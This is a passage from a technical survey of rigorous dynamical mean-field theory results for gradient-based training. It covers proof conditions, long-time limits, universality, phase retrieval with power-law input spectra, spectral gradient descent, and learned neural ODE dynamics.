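*Dynamical mean-field analysis of adaptive Langevin diffusions* (Fan, Ko and colleagues, 2025) added thermal noise in continuous time. In its model, Langevin dynamics samples the weights of a linear regression while a second equation adjusts their assumed prior according to the current distribution of all the weights. The drift that the prior exerts on each weight must have bounded first and second derivatives.

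Fan and colleagues also proved that the response function R describes the effect of a real perturbation, as physicists say it does. They perturbed single weights and showed that the average response converges to R. Celentano and colleagues had defined R through its equations and had not needed to show this.

In 2026, Dandi and colleagues made the physicists' cavity argument rigorous. They set one entry of the data matrix X to zero and expand the corresponding weight in powers of that entry. In the sum over weights that gives a training output, the zeroth-order terms give the Gaussian part, the first-order terms give the effect of having trained on that example, and the remainder is of order 1/√n. The proof requires bounds on how strongly each variable depends on each entry of X. This dependence can be of order one if the entry belongs to the variable's own weight or example, and is at most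 of order 1/√n if the entry affects the variable only through other weights or examples.

| Proof | Algorithms | Condition on the update | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celentano and colleagues | Gradient flow and similar flows | Lipschitz, with Lipschitz derivative | Independent entries |
| Gerbelot and colleagues | SGD, momentum, Langevin, in discrete steps | Polynomial growth | Gaussian, moderately uneven |
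| Fan and colleagues | Adaptive Langevin for linear regression | Two bounded derivatives | Independent entries |
| Dandi and colleagues | Discrete methods that alternate X and Xᵀ | Lipschitz | Independent entries |

The differences between the conditions matter for the solved cases. For example, the derivative of the squared hinge loss has a kink, so the loss satisfies the condition of Dandi and colleagues but not that of Celentano and colleagues. For the small-batch equations, Nishiyama and Imaizumi combine a discrete-time theorem with separate bounds on the errors from discretising the training process and the effective equation.

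### Why log d steps are too many

All four theorems keep the training time fixed as d grows, so they do not cover the escape from a random start in phase retrieval, which takes a time of order log d. A proof that covers the escape would have to show that finite-size errors, which are about as large as the initial overlap, grow more slowly than the overlap.

A spectral start avoids the problem, and Chen and Shen could also take the long-time limit. They assume that after a bounded number of steps, descent enters a region where the loss curves upwards in every direction, and stays there. The end point of the DMFT solution then gives the distribution of the final weights. The assumption always holds for strongly convex losses, because the whole space is such a region. The result does not cover systems that age.

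### Longer training with far more data

Han (2025), in *Long-time dynamics and universality of nonconvex gradient descent*, follows descent for much longer, but only when α is large. The weights then stay close to a deterministic vector u that obeys

u(t) = (1 − ητ) u(t−1) + ηδ w*

where η is the step size and the numbers τ and δ are updated at every step. This is gradient descent on the expected loss for Gaussian inputs. With weights of length about one, the distance between w and u is at most of order M_t/√α when α is below d, apart from logarithms.

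The factor M_t can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so in general the result holds for up to ε log d steps, for some small ε. This order is the best possible without further assumptions, because non-convex descent can diverge soon afterwards. If descent on the expected loss makes steady progress towards the solution, M_t stays small enough for the description to hold until convergence.

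For phase retrieval from a random start, Han proves that this works when α is much larger than d, so n must be much larger than d². In 1,000 dimensions, that is many more than a million examples, but in simulations random starts succeed with about 10,000, or α = 10. At that α, the factor 1/√α is 0.32, so the bound is weak even before accounting for M_t.

The theory also has no overfitting. Under the averaged loss, Celentano and colleagues estimate that the memory term is of order 1/α and the noise is of order 1/√α. Both disappear when α is large, leaving only the time at which learning happens. According to Han, it is an open problem whether DMFT holds for long times at fixed α.

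### Which inputs give the same curves

The theorems for independent entries also hold for non-Gaussian inputs, such as random signs, as long as the entries have mean zero, the right variance and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. This property, called universality, arises because each output is a sum of d small terms, so by the central limit theorem only the mean and variance of the entries matter.

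Extending the equations to non-Gaussian inputs requires a hidden vector w* that is spread over many coordinates. If w* had a single nonzero entry and the inputs were random signs, every phase retrieval label h₀² would equal one, and there would be nothing to learn. The theorems exclude this case through conditions on how the entries of w* and the starting weights are distributed.

Han's earlier *Entrywise dynamics and universality of general first order methods* (2024) describes single weights as well as averages, with error bounds for finite systems. It also settles a conjecture that the fully trained logistic classifier is universal in this sense. However, universality over a fixed number of steps does not guarantee universality during a long escape. Han's simulations of phase retrieval with α between 1 and d suggest that the input distribution can affect descent from a random start.

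Independent entries are a poor model of photographs, where neighbouring pixels have similar values. Gerbelot and colleagues allow correlated components, but only for Gaussian inputs whose covariance is well-conditioned, meaning that the smallest variance in any direction is not too far below the largest. In images and text embeddings, the measured variances, ranked from largest to smallest, often fall as a power law. If the i-th variance is proportional to 1/i², the largest variance in d dimensions is d² times the smallest, which is a factor of a million when d = 1,000.

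### Phase retrieval with power-law inputs

Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, solved phase retrieval for such inputs with unlimited data. The variances λ_i are proportional to i^(−a) with a > 1 and add up to one. The output is w·x, and the hidden vector is random, scaled so that its projection on the inputs has variance one. Gradient flow on the expected loss gives

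dw_i/dt = 4λ_i (1 − 3s) w_i + 8λ_i u w*_i

with u = Σ λ_i w_i w*_i and s = Σ λ_i w_i². These two averages fix the test loss. If all variances are equal, they also determine their own evolution. Here, the rate of change of u depends on a similar sum with λ_i², whose rate of change depends on one with λ_i³, and so on without end.

Training goes through three phases. First, u grows exponentially from about 1/√d to a fixed size. The growth is faster for larger a, because the total variance is fixed and a steeper spectrum puts more of it into the leading directions. At d = 1,000 the first direction has about 39% of the variance for a = 1.5 and 83% for a = 3. This phase still takes a time proportional to log d, so unequal variances change only the constant factor.

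Next, u and s approach one. Getting within ε of one takes a time of at most order

ε^(−2a/(a−1)) ln(1/ε)

whereas with equal variances it takes only about ln(1/ε). For a = 2, halving ε can therefore take 16 times as long. The true time may be shorter than this upper bound. Learning the first i directions takes a time of order i^a, and the remaining ones contain a share of the variance of order i^(1−a), which suggests a time of order ε^(−a/(a−1)).

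By the end of this phase the neuron predicts well, but most of its weights are still wrong. The mean squared error of the weights has hardly moved from its initial value, because the many directions with little variance barely affect the loss. In the third phase, each direction's squared error decays as exp(−16λ_i τ), where τ is the time since the second phase ended. The number of learned directions grows as τ^(1/a), and the total error falls by a fraction of about

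Γ(1 − 1/a) (βτ)^(1/a)/d,  β = 16/Σ_j j^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function. For a = 2 and d = 1,000, this gives a 1% reduction at τ ≈ 3 and a 10% reduction at τ ≈ 330. The slowest direction takes about 100,000.

Simulations of online SGD confirmed the phases and the exponents. When input variance differs widely across directions, a low test loss is therefore weak evidence that training has found w*. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out memorisation. In linear regression, training fits the most noise in the directions with the smallest sample variance. The same may be true of weak directions in phase retrieval with power-law inputs, but checking this would require a DMFT with reused data, which the existing theorems do not cover.

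### Removing the scale of the gradient

Gradient descent can also move in a useless direction when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment* (Braun, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studies inputs with variance 1 + λ along one direction v, perpendicular to w*, and variance 1 in all other directions. A network of d neurons with square activations learns the labels (w*·x)², again with unlimited data.

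While the weights are small, each step of gradient descent changes them in proportion to the average of y x xᵀ times the current weights. This average is a matrix with eigenvalue 3 along the signal w*, 1 + λ along the useless direction v and 1 in all other directions. With equal variances (λ = 0), the component along w* grows fastest. With λ = 9, the component along v grows at rate 10 and soon dominates. The direction v also forces gradient descent to take smaller steps to remain stable. The component along w* takes over only after the component along v has stopped growing.

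Spectral gradient descent sets all singular values of the gradient matrix to one and keeps its singular vectors. It is an idealised version of Muon, a recent optimiser for large networks, without the momentum. Let the network's matrix WWᵀ have size a along w*, b along v and c in every other direction. At first, √a, √b and √c each grow by exactly the step size η per step, however uneven the inputs are. The number of steps in this phase does not depend on d.

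Training as a whole still depends on the dimension. The analysis uses a step size η proportional to 1/√(d + λ), and √a can change by at most η per step, so the signal needs at least on the order of √(d + λ) steps to reach a fixed size. In simulations with power-law inputs and with finite data, spectral gradient descent also beat gradient descent. The DMFT theorems above do not apply to spectral gradient descent here, because the number of neurons grows with d and each update transforms the whole weight matrix at once.

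### Towards deep and sequential models

A deep network can be treated as a dynamical system in which every layer moves the state x a little. In the limit of many thin layers this becomes a neural ordinary differential equation, and the depth becomes a second time variable, called inference time. Urbani (2026), in *Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled non-linear dynamical systems (I)*, applies DMFT to such a system, with

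dx/dt = −μx + r(x, θ*)

Here μ keeps the state from growing without limit, r is a random Gaussian force field and θ* is a hidden control vector. The student model has the same force field but must learn θ*. Its training data are the initial state and the state at a later time, and training minimises the squared distance between the student's final state and the true one. Computing the gradient requires a second set of variables that runs backwards from the final time, as in backpropagation.

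Because the force field is Gaussian, the DMFT equations reduce to partial differential equations for a set of averages. Urbani solved these equations numerically for a simple case with online SGD and compared the learning curves with simulations. The derivation uses methods from physics and is not a proof.

Urbani also writes down versions with several layers, two-layer students, next-token prediction and training on a fixed data set, but computes no learning curves for them. The fixed-data version matters most for generalisation, since online SGD cannot overfit. This version would probably require correlation functions of two inference times and two training times. On a grid of 100 points for each time, one such function has 100 million entries.
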